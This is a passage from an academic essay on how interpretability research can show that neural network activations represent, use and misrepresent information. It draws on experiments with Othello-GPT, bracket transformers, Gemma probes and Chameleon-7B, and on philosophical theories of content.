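| Starting point | an output the network gets wrong | an input that lacks Z |
| Edit | towards the true label | towards a false label |
| Positive result | the output improves | the network mistakes the input for one with Z |
| Conclusion | this vector was wrong | such a vector could be wrong |

The flips by Canby and colleagues in the previous section come close to the test in the right-hand column. They are fairly good evidence that BERT's activations could be wrong about number, but no evidence that such a mistake explains any of the errors BERT makes on its own.

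Ayonrinde and Jaburi's wording suits properties that an input either has or lacks, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Even for these properties, "do not contain useful information about Z" can't be quite right, because a vector that reliably indicates that a text doesn't mention the bridge contains useful information about whether it does. A better wording would be that the vector doesn't indicate that Z is present.

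Their version also adds less to the condition on use than Harding's does. They summarise it as the requirement that representations "can be causally intervened on", but if a model uses some information, we'd already expect changing that information to mislead it. Their version still adds something, because causing a specific mistake is stronger evidence than impairing performance by ablation. But Harding introduced her condition to help explain why networks fail, which requires knowing whether a vector was wrong before anyone edited it.

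### Does a representation have to be able to be wrong?

Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of his criteria. He attributes to both Shea and Harding the idea that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure, and he objects to it with two counterexamples involving maps of Toronto.

In one example, a map is accurate, but its owner aligns the compass rose backwards and takes only half the right turns it shows. She reliably gets lost, though other people could navigate well with the same map. So failure doesn't have to come from a misrepresentation.

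Harding can agree, because she calls misrepresentation only one source of failure. Her test can also distinguish a false map from a misused one. This map has nothing to correct, so the test gives no reason to attribute the driver's failure to it. The example is a bigger problem for Harding's condition on use. Taking the map away might not make the driver any worse at navigating, in which case, by Harding's definition, the driver isn't using its information about the streets, even though she consults it at every turn.

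Yetman's other map gets the highways right and everything else wrong. Correcting the errors wouldn't help a driver who stays on the highways, so Harding's test would detect no misrepresentation, even though the map is wrong about most of the city.

Yetman anticipates the reply that representation is relative to a task, and that for highway driving this map doesn't represent side streets. He thinks this reply gives up too much, because having a map of Toronto should help explain someone's trips between any two points in the city. Researchers can recover some of this generality by repeating the test on several tasks, such as finding an address on a side street, where correcting the map would help the driver.

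Errors can also go undetected within a single task. The circuit discussed earlier compares two shapes and two faces, and answers yes if both pairs match or neither does. Suppose both pairs match, but its two internal variables both record "different". The errors cancel, and the circuit correctly answers yes. If we correct only the face variable, the circuit answers no, so by Harding's test the face variable wasn't misrepresenting anything, even though it was wrong about the faces.

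Harding says that incorrect representations "typically – though not always" harm performance, so her "if and only if" is too strong. If a correction improves the output as expected, that is good evidence of an error, but a lack of improvement is much weaker evidence that the vector was right.

Yetman also mentions knowledge, a representational state that can't be false, since nobody can know something untrue. But Harding's condition concerns the vehicle, and the brain state involved in knowing that it is raining could presumably have occurred on a dry day as part of a false belief.

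Yetman's examples weaken the connection between error and failure, but they don't include a representation that couldn't be wrong, and the second map is wrong about most of Toronto.

### Wrong by whose standard?

In the waltzes example, linguists supply the label "noun" and a researcher sets the task of judging grammar. Steve, the philosopher in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, doubts that this kind of error belongs to the network. If a language model writes that the earth is flat, he says, it misrepresents the earth only relative to our understanding, much as a false Wikipedia article does. Judged by its own task of predicting the next token, the model may be doing well.

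One commenter replies that a horse neuron's response to a cow at night is mistaken if and only if it leads the observer to make bad predictions. If the observer thinks brown fur and black and white patches are equally likely, the neuron may mean "horse or cow at night". If the observer confidently expects a horse and a flashlight reveals a cow, the observer was wrong.

This reply applies naturally to language models, which are trained to make predictions. Suppose a story describes an animal in a dark field, and the model's activation vector for "horse" leads it to predict "neighed" when the next word is "mooed". If changing the vector from "horse" to "cow" would have made "mooed" more likely, the vector counts as a misrepresentation under Harding's test, with next-word prediction as the task. Her version also separates the vector's contribution from the many other things that can make a prediction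 bad.

We should not judge the model by what happens later, because almost any prediction would improve if the model were given the answer. If the story so far makes a horse 90% likely and a cow 10% likely, a vector that the proxies decode as 90/10 is not mistaken, even if the animal turns out to be a cow. Harding allows the true answer to be a distribution, so the correct intervention here would target 90/10, and there would be nothing to correct.

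But correcting an activation to match the true label can make the model's prediction worse. Suppose a model is completing an essay by someone who often writes "the keys is", and its activations represent "keys" as singular. Correcting "singular" to "plural" improves the output if the task is to choose the grammatical verb, but worsens it if the task is to predict what this writer will put next. Harding's test therefore gives different results for the same vector and the same true label, depending on the task.

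We could instead judge error by the task the network was trained on, which is a less arbitrary standard because training adjusted the weights to do well at that task. Function-based theories develop this idea by explaining error in terms of what a state was selected or trained to do. But many models are trained in several stages with different objectives. Harding's BERT, for example, learned to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence follows another before it learned to judge grammar.

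Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, reject any standard based on a system's history, because that history is outside the system and has no causal role in what it does now. They hold that a state is supposed to indicate something only if the system can, at least in principle, discover its own mistakes. Someone who mistakes a rope for a snake expects that it can move and bite, and can later realise that it can't. A simple feed-forward network has no such expectations. If it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as "old", they argue, it has correctly detected wrinkles and made no mistake from its own perspective.

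Their requirement gives a system a standard of its own, but it is very demanding. Under it, a frog that snapped at dots on a screen all its life, and had no way of finding out that they weren't flies, would never be wrong about them. Harding's test doesn't require a system to be able to discover its errors. If an edit towards "young" makes the network's estimate of the person's age more accurate, then the vector was wrong about age relative to that task. This may be enough for an engineer who wants to know why the network fails on made-up faces.

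The engineer could, however, have chosen different labels, so that Z is whether a face looks old or young. The painted face does look old, so the vector is right about Z, and the network fails because looks are a poor guide to age. The task, vector and output are the same in both explanations. We can use a stipulated task to judge whether a vector is wrong about a given property, but not to determine whether the vector is about a person's age or only about how old they look.

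## What have experiments found when they tested for use as well as decodability?

A good test case needs a property that researchers can compute exactly, a way to change it inside the network, and a prediction of how the output should then change. A network trained on the board game Othello meets all three requirements, and its activations are probably the clearest example of ones that pass tests for both decodability and use.

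### Othello-GPT

Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are full, but you have to work through the flips to know the colour of each disc.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. Each token names one of the 60 squares where players can move, and the training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only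 0.02% when Li and colleagues left out every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. These are the lowest error rates at any layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| One hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

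*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes how such a result could mislead. The activations might only preserve the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules in its own training and replayed the game. The same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network, whose activations also preserve information about the moves, and this is some evidence against that explanation. But training could have made the moves easier to read, so the explanation remains possible until someone edits the activations.

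### Editing the board

While the network was running, Li and colleagues used a gradient edit, guided by the hidden-layer probe, to change the probe's reading of a single disc, for example from white to black. Editing one layer was unlikely to be enough, because later layers also use the vectors at earlier moves, which still reflect the old board. In one example, the next layer restored the original colour. They therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards.

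Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal. If the edited board has N legal moves, Li and colleagues take the N moves the network rates most probable, then count the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out. If a network's top eight moves include seven of the eight legal ones, it has made two errors, because it included one illegal move and left out one legal move.

The table also includes later experiments from *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), which used a simpler edit.

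| Experiment | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li: change a disc's colour, reachable board | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li: change a square, unreachable board | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda: change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda: make a full square empty | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Errors come in pairs, so an average of 0.12 means that the network picked exactly the right moves in at least 94% of cases.

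No legal game could produce the unreachable boards. If the edits worked only by making the network respond as if a different sequence of legal moves had been played, they should fail on these boards, because no such sequence exists. But they worked slightly better than on reachable boards. This is good evidence that the later layers use something like a board and don't just work from the list of moves.

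Li and colleagues also edited the squares one at a time and measured how much each edit changed the probability of the network's top move. For the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. For a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too. This makes sense because choosing a strong move depends on more of the board than checking whether a move is legal.

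### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation was non-linear because the linear probes had done so badly. Nanda and colleagues found that the problem was the labels. They trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and these reached 99.6% accuracy. In their comparison, the best linear probe for black and white reached 75.0%, and the best probe with a hidden layer reached 98.7%.

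The colour labels create an exclusive-or problem like the one discussed earlier. Black moves on odd turns and white on even turns, so a disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd turn or "yours" on an even one. Neither whose disc it is nor whether the turn is odd helps predict its colour without the other. A linear probe can still detect empty squares. If it identified all of them and chose black or white with equal probability for every disc, it would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, close to the 20.4% to 23.1% that Li and colleagues measured.

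The better labels also made editing easier. Instead of taking repeated gradient steps, Nanda and colleagues added a single "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector at each layer, which worked about as well. They also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's, which suggests how the network could compute the relative labels.

Linear probes for colour failed on Othello-GPT because of the choice of labels, so a researcher who had tried only those probes might have wrongly reported that the model has no usable representation of the board.

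### How complete is the board model?

An accuracy of 99.6% per square leaves about one wrong square for every four boards. We can't tell from this number alone whether the errors come from the network or the probe. Li and colleagues found that moderately sized probes did best on squares that had been in their current state for some time, but not for too long. They suggest that the network takes a while to update its information about a square and later starts to lose it.

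*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network updates its model of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this order. For each position, they found the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right and the earliest at which the network's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. If the network always worked out the moves from the complete board, the probes should get the board right at an earlier layer. From about move 30, halfway through the game, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this became more common as the game went on.

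They suggest that simpler rules may be enough near the end of the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Yet editing the network's representation of the board in 1,000 late positions still worked, with an average of only 0.112 errors. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether the network exploits superficial statistics or continuously maintains a representation of the board, and these late positions suggest that it may do both.

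*MetaOthello* (2026) defines a family of games by a starting board, an update rule for how each move changes the board, and a validation rule for which moves are legal on a given board. In these terms, decoding the board from Othello-GPT is evidence that its activations keep track of the results of the update rule. The edits are evidence that later layers apply something like the validation rule to that board, although they may do so less strictly in late positions.

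Other recent work mostly tests decodability. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board layout without supervision with up to 99% accuracy, and that the models learned similar board features. They consider this much stronger evidence for a board model than the earlier work provided. Similar results across several models make it less likely that the finding is peculiar to one network, but recovering the layout accurately doesn't show that a model uses it.

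Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asks how much of a probe's score the input already explains. A simple program could give each disc the colour of the player who placed it and never flip anything. It would get every empty square right, along with every disc that had been flipped an even number of times. Garg compares a probe's score with a floor, which is what simple information can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

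share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Othello, the moves determine the board, so a probe could in principle score 100%. Suppose, for example, that a program that never flips discs scored 80%. A probe that scored 90% would have closed only half the gap between that floor and a perfect score. Garg re-examined four well-known probing studies this way, including the Othello one, using a floor computed from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others. For Othello-GPT, the edits to the model's activations are separate evidence that doesn't depend on how high the probes scored.

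### Othello-GPT and the three conditions

Othello-GPT clearly meets Harding's information condition. Nanda and colleagues trained probes that succeeded on 1,000 held-out games, and Li and colleagues' comparison with an untrained network shows that a random network would give only part of the result.

The evidence for use is also strong, although the edits replace information about a square, whereas Harding's ablations remove it. Even making a square "empty" gives it a definite label. But successfully changing a label is more specific evidence than causing damage by removing information. The scoring also partly serves as Harding's control condition. To score well, the network has to pick all the legal moves on a board that differs in exactly one square, so an edit that disturbed other relevant squares would usually cause errors. An edit could still disturb squares that don't affect which moves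 are legal without lowering the score.

Misrepresentation is harder to judge. The edits change a square of a correct board to a false value, and the network then predicts moves that would be legal if that value were true. This meets Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that a vector *could* be wrong. Harding's test requires a mistake the network makes on its own, and the network trained on random games makes hardly any. The one trained on championship games is a better candidate, because 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal. One could check whether the probes find a wrong square in those positions and, if they do, whether correcting it leads the network to predict a legal move.

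### Decodable but apparently unused: brackets

Othello might be unusual, since it's hard to pick legal moves without knowing the board. Many properties that probes can find are less important to the task. Garg credits Ravichander and colleagues (2021) and the amnesic probing study discussed earlier with the point that a network doesn't necessarily use information that a probe can decode.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested for both decodability and use in a setting almost as well controlled as Othello. They trained very small transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. Depth is the number of open brackets, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this example. Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree that describes the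 nesting. The strings used 20 to 40 types of bracket, so a network can't easily guess the right closing bracket.

Sharma and colleagues measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions away from their partners, and the networks got at least 98.2% of these right. Linear probes could decode depth and distance to some extent, and another probe identified the open bracket every time. At a closing bracket, the second layer directed at least about 98% of its attention to the matching opening bracket.

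They then removed the directions that the depth and distance probes used, or blocked attention from the closing bracket to its partner.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove depth directions | 0 |
| Remove 2 distance directions | −0.000 |
| Remove 2 random directions | −0.197 |
| Remove 8 distance directions | −0.015 |
| Remove 8 random directions | −0.485 |
| Block the link to the matching bracket | −0.967 |
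| Block a random link | −0.014 |

Here −0.967 means accuracy fell by 96.7 percentage points. The depth and attention results come from harder versions of the task, and the distance results come from a base model.

From an experiment in an appendix, Sharma and colleagues conclude that the attention mechanism probably does use depth and distance, although the networks otherwise appear to encode them without using them. To decide where to attend, a transformer computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at each earlier one, and attends most where the two match best. Sharma and colleagues removed the parts of the queries and keys that lined up with their probes' directions. Attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.778 when they removed 8 dimensions, and by 0.890 when they removed 32.

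These results can both be true if the edits took place at different points in the computation. The probes read the vector after the network's final layer. If the researchers also removed the directions there, attention had already found the matching bracket, so the removal came too late to affect the search. The query and key edits came earlier, but they aren't conclusive either, because Sharma and colleagues don't compare them with removing random dimensions from the queries and keys, and random edits elsewhere in the network did a lot of damage. Still, it is safer to conclude that the network doesn't use the directions after its last layer than that it doesn't use them at all.

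In another appendix experiment, Sharma and colleagues removed the direction that identified the open bracket from the same vectors. Accuracy fell much less than when they blocked the attention link. They take this to mean that the network uses the information in its attention pattern instead. But the output layer receives only the final vector, so if the network still chooses the right type of closing bracket out of 20 or more, the information must still be in that vector in some form. The edit probably left some of it in place, and the depth and distance edits might have done the same.

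Accuracy on closing brackets may also miss a use for depth. You don't need depth to predict a bracket's type once you know that one is about to close, but depth does matter for predicting the next token in general, because the strings could end only when no bracket was open and a bracket always had to close at the maximum depth. Measuring the networks' predictions at those points might show that they use depth.

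Calling distance "decodable" overstates the result. In the base model, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the true distances but an R² of −0.17, which means that its squared errors were larger than if it had guessed the average every time. Such a probe would hardly count as successful by Harding's definition. Depth is a better example, with a correlation of 0.67 in the base model and an R² between 0.71 and 0.89 in the harder versions.

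Sharma and colleagues repeated the experiment with artificial sentences in which up to three other nouns separate a verb from the subject it must agree with. A probe read the subject's grammatical number with at least 99% accuracy. In three of four training runs, blocking a single attention link from the verb to the subject reduced the network's accuracy to chance. In the fourth, they had to block links in both layers. The subject's number was therefore decodable, and the network also needed to retrieve it.

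All of these networks have only two layers, one attention head per layer, and between about 15,000 and 138,000 parameters, compared with 25 million in Othello-GPT. Larger networks could spread the same computation over many heads, in which case blocking one link might have very little effect.

### What a truth probe reads

Tiwari and colleagues found that parts of a single probe differed in how much they affected the answers of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They started with a truth direction that affects the model's answers and tested which of the features aligned with it are responsible. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the answer flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with about 6% for features that mattered only to the probe.

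The 27% figure comes from removing 54 shared features. Removing 16 shared features gave 13%, against 6% for 16 probe-only features, so the gap is closer to a factor of two than four when the number of features is the same. Across five repetitions with different seeds and samples, the averages were 10.5% for shared features and 5.9% for probe-only ones.

Removing 16 shared features from a model that had been told to deceive changed 86 of its 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This imbalance is what you'd expect if the features had been contributing evidence for "True". The model still answered "True" or "False" in every case, so its output hadn't broken down into nonsense. Removing the features didn't make it more accurate.

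A probe's largest weights were a poor guide to which features affected the network's answers. The 16 features that aligned best with the probe flipped 6.1% of answers. When Tiwari and colleagues instead took into account how active each feature was, the 16 they selected flipped 17.6%. A feature can have a large weight in the probe and still contribute little because it is rarely active. So even when the probe's direction as a whole affects the output, we can't infer the network's mechanism from the probe's weights.

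### Separate circuits for the probe and the output

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, replaced part of each layer with a sparse set of features, then worked backwards from a score to find which features contributed to it. Researchers usually use this method to trace the score of the next token. Palit and colleagues also traced the score of a linear probe for a concept such as toxicity, and compared the two sets of features.

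A model might recognise a toxic quotation, for instance, but safely continue the sentence with "removed". The features that contribute to the toxicity score could then differ from those that contribute to the next word. The table shows the effect on Gemma-2-2B of removing features that appeared in only one of the two sets, or in both.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
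|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Probe only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Next token only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues call this a double dissociation, a pattern in which damaging either of two mechanisms leaves the other intact. Part of the pattern, which looks very clean for toxicity, follows from how they selected the features. The "probe only" group leaves out every feature that their method identified as important to the next token, so removing the group should have little effect on that token. The shared features are more relevant to whether the model uses the information. Removing those lowered the toxicity score by about as much and changed the next token in 38% of cases.

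The measure is also coarse. The most probable token can stay the same while its probability falls from 90% to 60%, and the toxicity information might influence a later word instead. So the model may still have used toxicity information, even though the 0% result shows that the removed features didn't determine the top prediction at that point in those prompts.

Palit and colleagues acknowledge that the separation was weaker for truthfulness, where even the probe-only features affected a quarter of the next tokens. The results also varied between models. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the shared features changed 78% of the next tokens but raised the toxicity score instead of lowering it.

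### Chameleon-7B, layer by layer

The place where a property is easiest to decode may not be the place where an edit has the most effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both text and images. A probe could tell prompts about navigation from prompts about Boolean logic with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers, but an edit that damaged navigation had its largest effect at layer 5 and almost none at layer 20.

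Zhang and colleagues calculated the difference between the average text and image embeddings and removed that direction from the model's activations while it answered text-only questions. At layer 5, accuracy on navigation fell by 27.6 percentage points and accuracy on Boolean logic rose by 5.6. Removing random directions didn't reproduce this pattern, even when they were scaled to change the activations by the same amount.

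Zhang and colleagues attribute the probe's perfect accuracy to a difference in vocabulary. Navigation prompts contain words like "left" and "forward", while Boolean prompts contain words like "True" and "and". The probe therefore detects which kind of question the model received, not the spatial reasoning that the edit is meant to disrupt.

They addressed this by training other probes only on navigation questions, which list steps and ask whether someone who follows them will return to the starting point. At layer 5, a probe predicted whether the person would end up ahead of or behind the start with a balanced accuracy of 80.7%. (Balanced accuracy gives each label equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.) Some spatial information is therefore present at that layer. But the edit removed the text–image direction, not the information this probe used, so it didn't directly test whether the model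 uses the end point.

The drop in accuracy also needs careful interpretation. In a related experiment on the same tasks, the unedited model scored only 41.2% on navigation. If it started at about that level here, the edit brought it down to around 14%. A model without any spatial information could still score about 50% by guessing yes or no, so a score of 14% suggests that the edit also affected how the model gave its answer, for example by stopping it from giving a clear yes or no. In Harding's terms, this isn't quite the damage we'd expect from removing spatial information.

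A second model, BAGEL, uses one pathway to understand images and another to generate them. Zhang and colleagues tested directions from both pathways. A probe along the direction from the understanding pathway could distinguish navigation from Boolean prompts with 72.9% accuracy at one late layer, but removing that direction from the late layers had no selective effect on spatial tasks. When they removed 16 directions instead, accuracy fell by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and by 32.3 on the controls. The model needed something in those 16 directions, but because accuracy fell on the controls too, we can't tell whether spatial information was part of it.

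In Qwen3-VL-32B, the largest model in the study at 32 billion parameters, a probe could predict the end point in navigation questions with a balanced accuracy of 86.7%. Removing a text–image direction from the first 16 layers reduced accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 89.3% to 7.3%, but raised accuracy on navigation by 39.3 points. If this direction carried the spatial information that the model uses to navigate, removing it should have made navigation worse. The probe for the end point didn't predict the effect of removing the direction.

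### How often do decodability and use part company?

Experiments have found properties that are decodable but unused often enough that a successful probe can't establish use, but we can't estimate from these studies how common such properties are. Each team chose a few properties, and some were looking for a dissociation between decodability and use. Estimating a rate would require a list of properties chosen in advance, with the same kind of probe and edit for each. The amnesic probing study came closest, with six linguistic properties, but its method of removing them also damaged a lot of other information.

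The comparison is also difficult because almost everything differs between experiments:

| Network | What the probe read | What researchers edited | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | State of each square | Probe's reading of a square | Legal moves on the edited board |
| Bracket transformers | Depth, distance, open bracket | Probe directions, attention links | Accuracy on closing brackets |
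| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | Truth | Features that line up with the probe | "True" and "False" answers |
| Gemma-2-2B | Toxicity, truthfulness | Features behind the probe's score | Most probable next token |
| Chameleon-7B | Type of question, end point | Text–image direction | Accuracy on spatial and logical tasks |

The Othello-GPT experiment was the only one in which researchers changed the same property that the probe read to a specific new value and checked the output against an exact prediction. In the other experiments, they removed something or blocked a route. Removal can miss some of the information, come too late in the computation or damage something else, and the results for brackets and Chameleon-7B show signs of these problems. So the positive result for Othello is stronger evidence that a model uses the information than the negative results are that the information goes unused.

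In the better-controlled experiments, networks seem to use the properties that their tasks require: the board in Othello, the type of the open bracket and the number of the subject. Depth isn't needed to match a closing bracket, and removing it had no effect on how well the networks did so. Researchers might therefore be able to predict whether a network uses a decodable property by first asking whether the task can be done without it. The prediction could still fail if a network finds an unexpected shortcut, as Othello-GPT seems to do late in the game.

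It is also unclear how far these results extend to the most capable models. The clearest evidence comes from networks with at most 25 million parameters and tasks with exact rules. Experiments on larger models go up to 32 billion parameters, and none includes a frontier model of 2026. They also involve properties such as truth and toxicity, for which researchers can't specify the correct output after an edit as precisely as they can list the legal moves in Othello.

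## What makes activations about one thing rather than another?

When a language model processes "She flew to Paris", the activation vector at the last word correlates with the word "Paris", with the passage being about the French city, and with the contexts in which the word usually occurs, such as sentences that mention France or the Louvre. Probes may succeed for all three. If editing the vector makes "Louvre" a less likely continuation, that result is also consistent with the vector being about any of them. So a vector that meets the conditions on information and use could still be about a word, a city or a pattern in text.

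Philosophers disagree about what kind of fact would settle the matter, and some doubt that there is anything to settle.

### What causes the vector

Under the strict standard in Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), a signal carries information only about what it makes certain. A vector that identifies the word "Paris" makes it certain that the word occurred, but not that the passage is about the French city, since it could be about Paris, Texas. The vector therefore carries information about the word but not about the French city. It also carries information about the word's typical contexts, because identifying a word settles which contexts are typical of it, so the definition can't separate the word from its contexts.

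A vector in a later layer might be nearly the same for "Paris" and "the French capital", but different for Paris, Texas. The vector would then more plausibly be about the city than about the word "Paris". Researchers can look for such vectors by choosing some passages that refer to the city without using the word, and others that use the word for something else.

Even then, a text-only model has encountered the city only through writing. Jerry Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987) offers a rule for choosing between such links. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate it with a mule painted to look like a zebra. The mule can trigger someone's concept of a zebra, but only because zebras trigger it, so the concept is about zebras. The rule seems to imply that our model's vector is about words, because the vector is linked to the city only through expressions for the city. If people began using those expressions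 for somewhere else, the same text would still produce the same vector. But similar reasoning would imply that a historian who knows Carthage only from books thinks about words rather than Carthage, which few people would accept.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that activations can represent things they are linked to only indirectly. For example, cats cause people to write about cats, and that text shapes a model's activations. A state also doesn't have to be an effect of what it represents. A barometer reading represents a coming storm even though neither causes the other; falling air pressure causes both.

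The philosopher Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out a difficulty for this defence. People often mention things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. Also, the causal chain leading to the "Paris" vector includes the city, the people who wrote about it and the word they used, and the chain alone doesn't determine which of these the vector is about.

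### What the vector is for

In function-based theories, also called teleosemantics, which of the links matters depends on why the system has the state. Pumping blood explains why animals have hearts, and the sound of the heartbeat doesn't, so the heart's function is to pump. A heart that fails to pump still has that function, and a state can likewise fail to indicate what it has the function of indicating. These theories can therefore explain error, which purely causal theories struggle to do. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) is a classic statement of the view.

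Function theorists disagree about cases like the toad, which snaps at small, dark, moving things, many of them flies. Karen Neander, who defends her theory in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), holds that the toad's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, because its function is to be produced by such things. But snapping benefits the toad because flies are food. Harding describes Neander's theory as emphasising the part of a system that produces a representation, and Millikan's as emphasising the part that consumes it.

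In a network, the upstream system produces a vector and the downstream system consumes it. The upstream system responds to tokens, so a producer-based theory suggests that the "Paris" vector is about the word. On a consumer-based theory, what the vector is about depends on what has to be true for the downstream system to succeed by relying on it. If that system's function is to predict text, the text has to continue as passages about Paris usually do, whereas if its function is to answer questions correctly, the vector has to fit the facts about the city.

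Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines functions with other relations in a theory he calls varitel semantics. A task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly and that has been stabilised by natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the system going. A state represents whatever it correlates with, or structurally corresponds to, in a way that directly explains how the system performs its task function. If that function is to predict text, the "Paris" vector's correlation with the word's typical contexts directly explains why the vector is useful. Its correlation with the city seems to help only because the city affects what people write.

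### How training could supply a function

Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, might play the part that natural selection plays in biology. It repeatedly adjusts each weight w to lower the loss L:

w ← w − α ∂L/∂w

Here α sets the size of the step. Suppose a larger w would help the network use the "Paris" vector to give "France" a higher probability in passages where "France" comes next. Increasing w would then lower the loss, so training increases it. After many such steps, we can explain the weight's value by what it helped the network do, much as we explain why animals have hearts.

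Goldstein and Levinstein think gradient descent is similar enough to natural selection for function-based theories to apply. Unlike random mutation, gradient descent changes weights in the direction that lowers loss, but they argue that both processes create a goal and normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. Gradient descent also changes a single network rather than selecting among a population, which makes it more like learning from feedback. Harding points out that selection also happens among models, because less successful ones soon fall out of use.

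Some features of a trained network may have no such history. Linear probes could find sentiment in randomised copies of BERT, so some of the information in trained activations may have been present before training. To claim that the "Paris" vector has a function, we need evidence that its link with the word or the city helped lower the loss during training.

Developers often train a model on several objectives, which raises a further difficulty. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it for a while, so people go on writing "The capital of Poland is Warsaw". Continuing with "Warsaw" is then a success for a model whose function is to predict text, because it is still the most likely word, but a failure for a model whose function is to answer correctly.

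Many chatbots are first trained to predict text (pre-training) and then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. Williams argues that pre-training gives a model the function of producing probable text, while RLHF can give it the function of producing appropriate answers, including true ones. He reasons that RLHF selects against bad answers because of what they mean.

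Pre-training and RLHF differ less than they seem to, because a rater who hasn't heard about Kraków will also prefer "Warsaw". Williams argues that pre-training doesn't aim at truth, because probability drives the changes to the weights and truth only correlates with probability. By the same reasoning, RLHF aims at the raters' approval. Raters sometimes check the facts, which gives the real city some influence on training, but some of the people who wrote the pre-training text checked them too.

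Tasks set in the prompt create another problem. GPT-3's developers didn't train it specifically to work out which person "she" refers to, and no weight changes when a prompt asks it to. Harding says it's unclear whether learning from a prompt counts as a stabilising process. One reply is that new functions can derive from old ones. In Millikan's example, a chameleon's skin has the function of matching its background, so on a new kind of surface it has the function of matching that surface, even if no earlier chameleon ever showed the same pattern. Training might similarly give a model the general function of doing what its prompt calls for.

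### Swampman

Donald Davidson's "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987) contains the best-known challenge to theories that make content depend on history. In his thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, creates Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. Swampman behaves just as the person would, but neither evolution nor learning shaped his states. If content requires such a history, none of his thoughts are about anything.

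The equivalent for a network would be one whose weights came from a random number generator but happened to match a trained model's exactly. (Copying a model's file passes on the results of training, much as reproduction passes on genes, so an ordinary copy isn't a counterexample.) The random network would have the same activations and outputs as the trained one for every input, so with the same stipulated task it would get the same results on all of Harding's tests.

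According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but responds that Swampman can acquire it by interacting with his environment and learning from feedback. A model with fixed weights can't learn in this way. It might still acquire functions if people kept it running because its answers were useful, since Shea also counts contributions to a system's persistence as a basis for functions.

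A function theorist can add that the random network got a working mechanism by luck, whereas training explains why the other network has one. But this difference doesn't affect how either network arrives at a particular answer, and the same edit to the "Paris" vector would cause the same mistake in both. History therefore seems more relevant to why a network has a mechanism than to how the mechanism works. If content does depend on history, researchers can't determine it from weights and activations alone and will also need to know how the model was trained.

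### Roles and maps

Conceptual-role theories make content depend on how a system's states relate to each other. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend this approach in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). The "Paris" vector might be about Paris because it leads the model to answer "France" when asked about countries and "Seine" when asked about rivers. The random network's vector has the same role, so on this view it has the same content.

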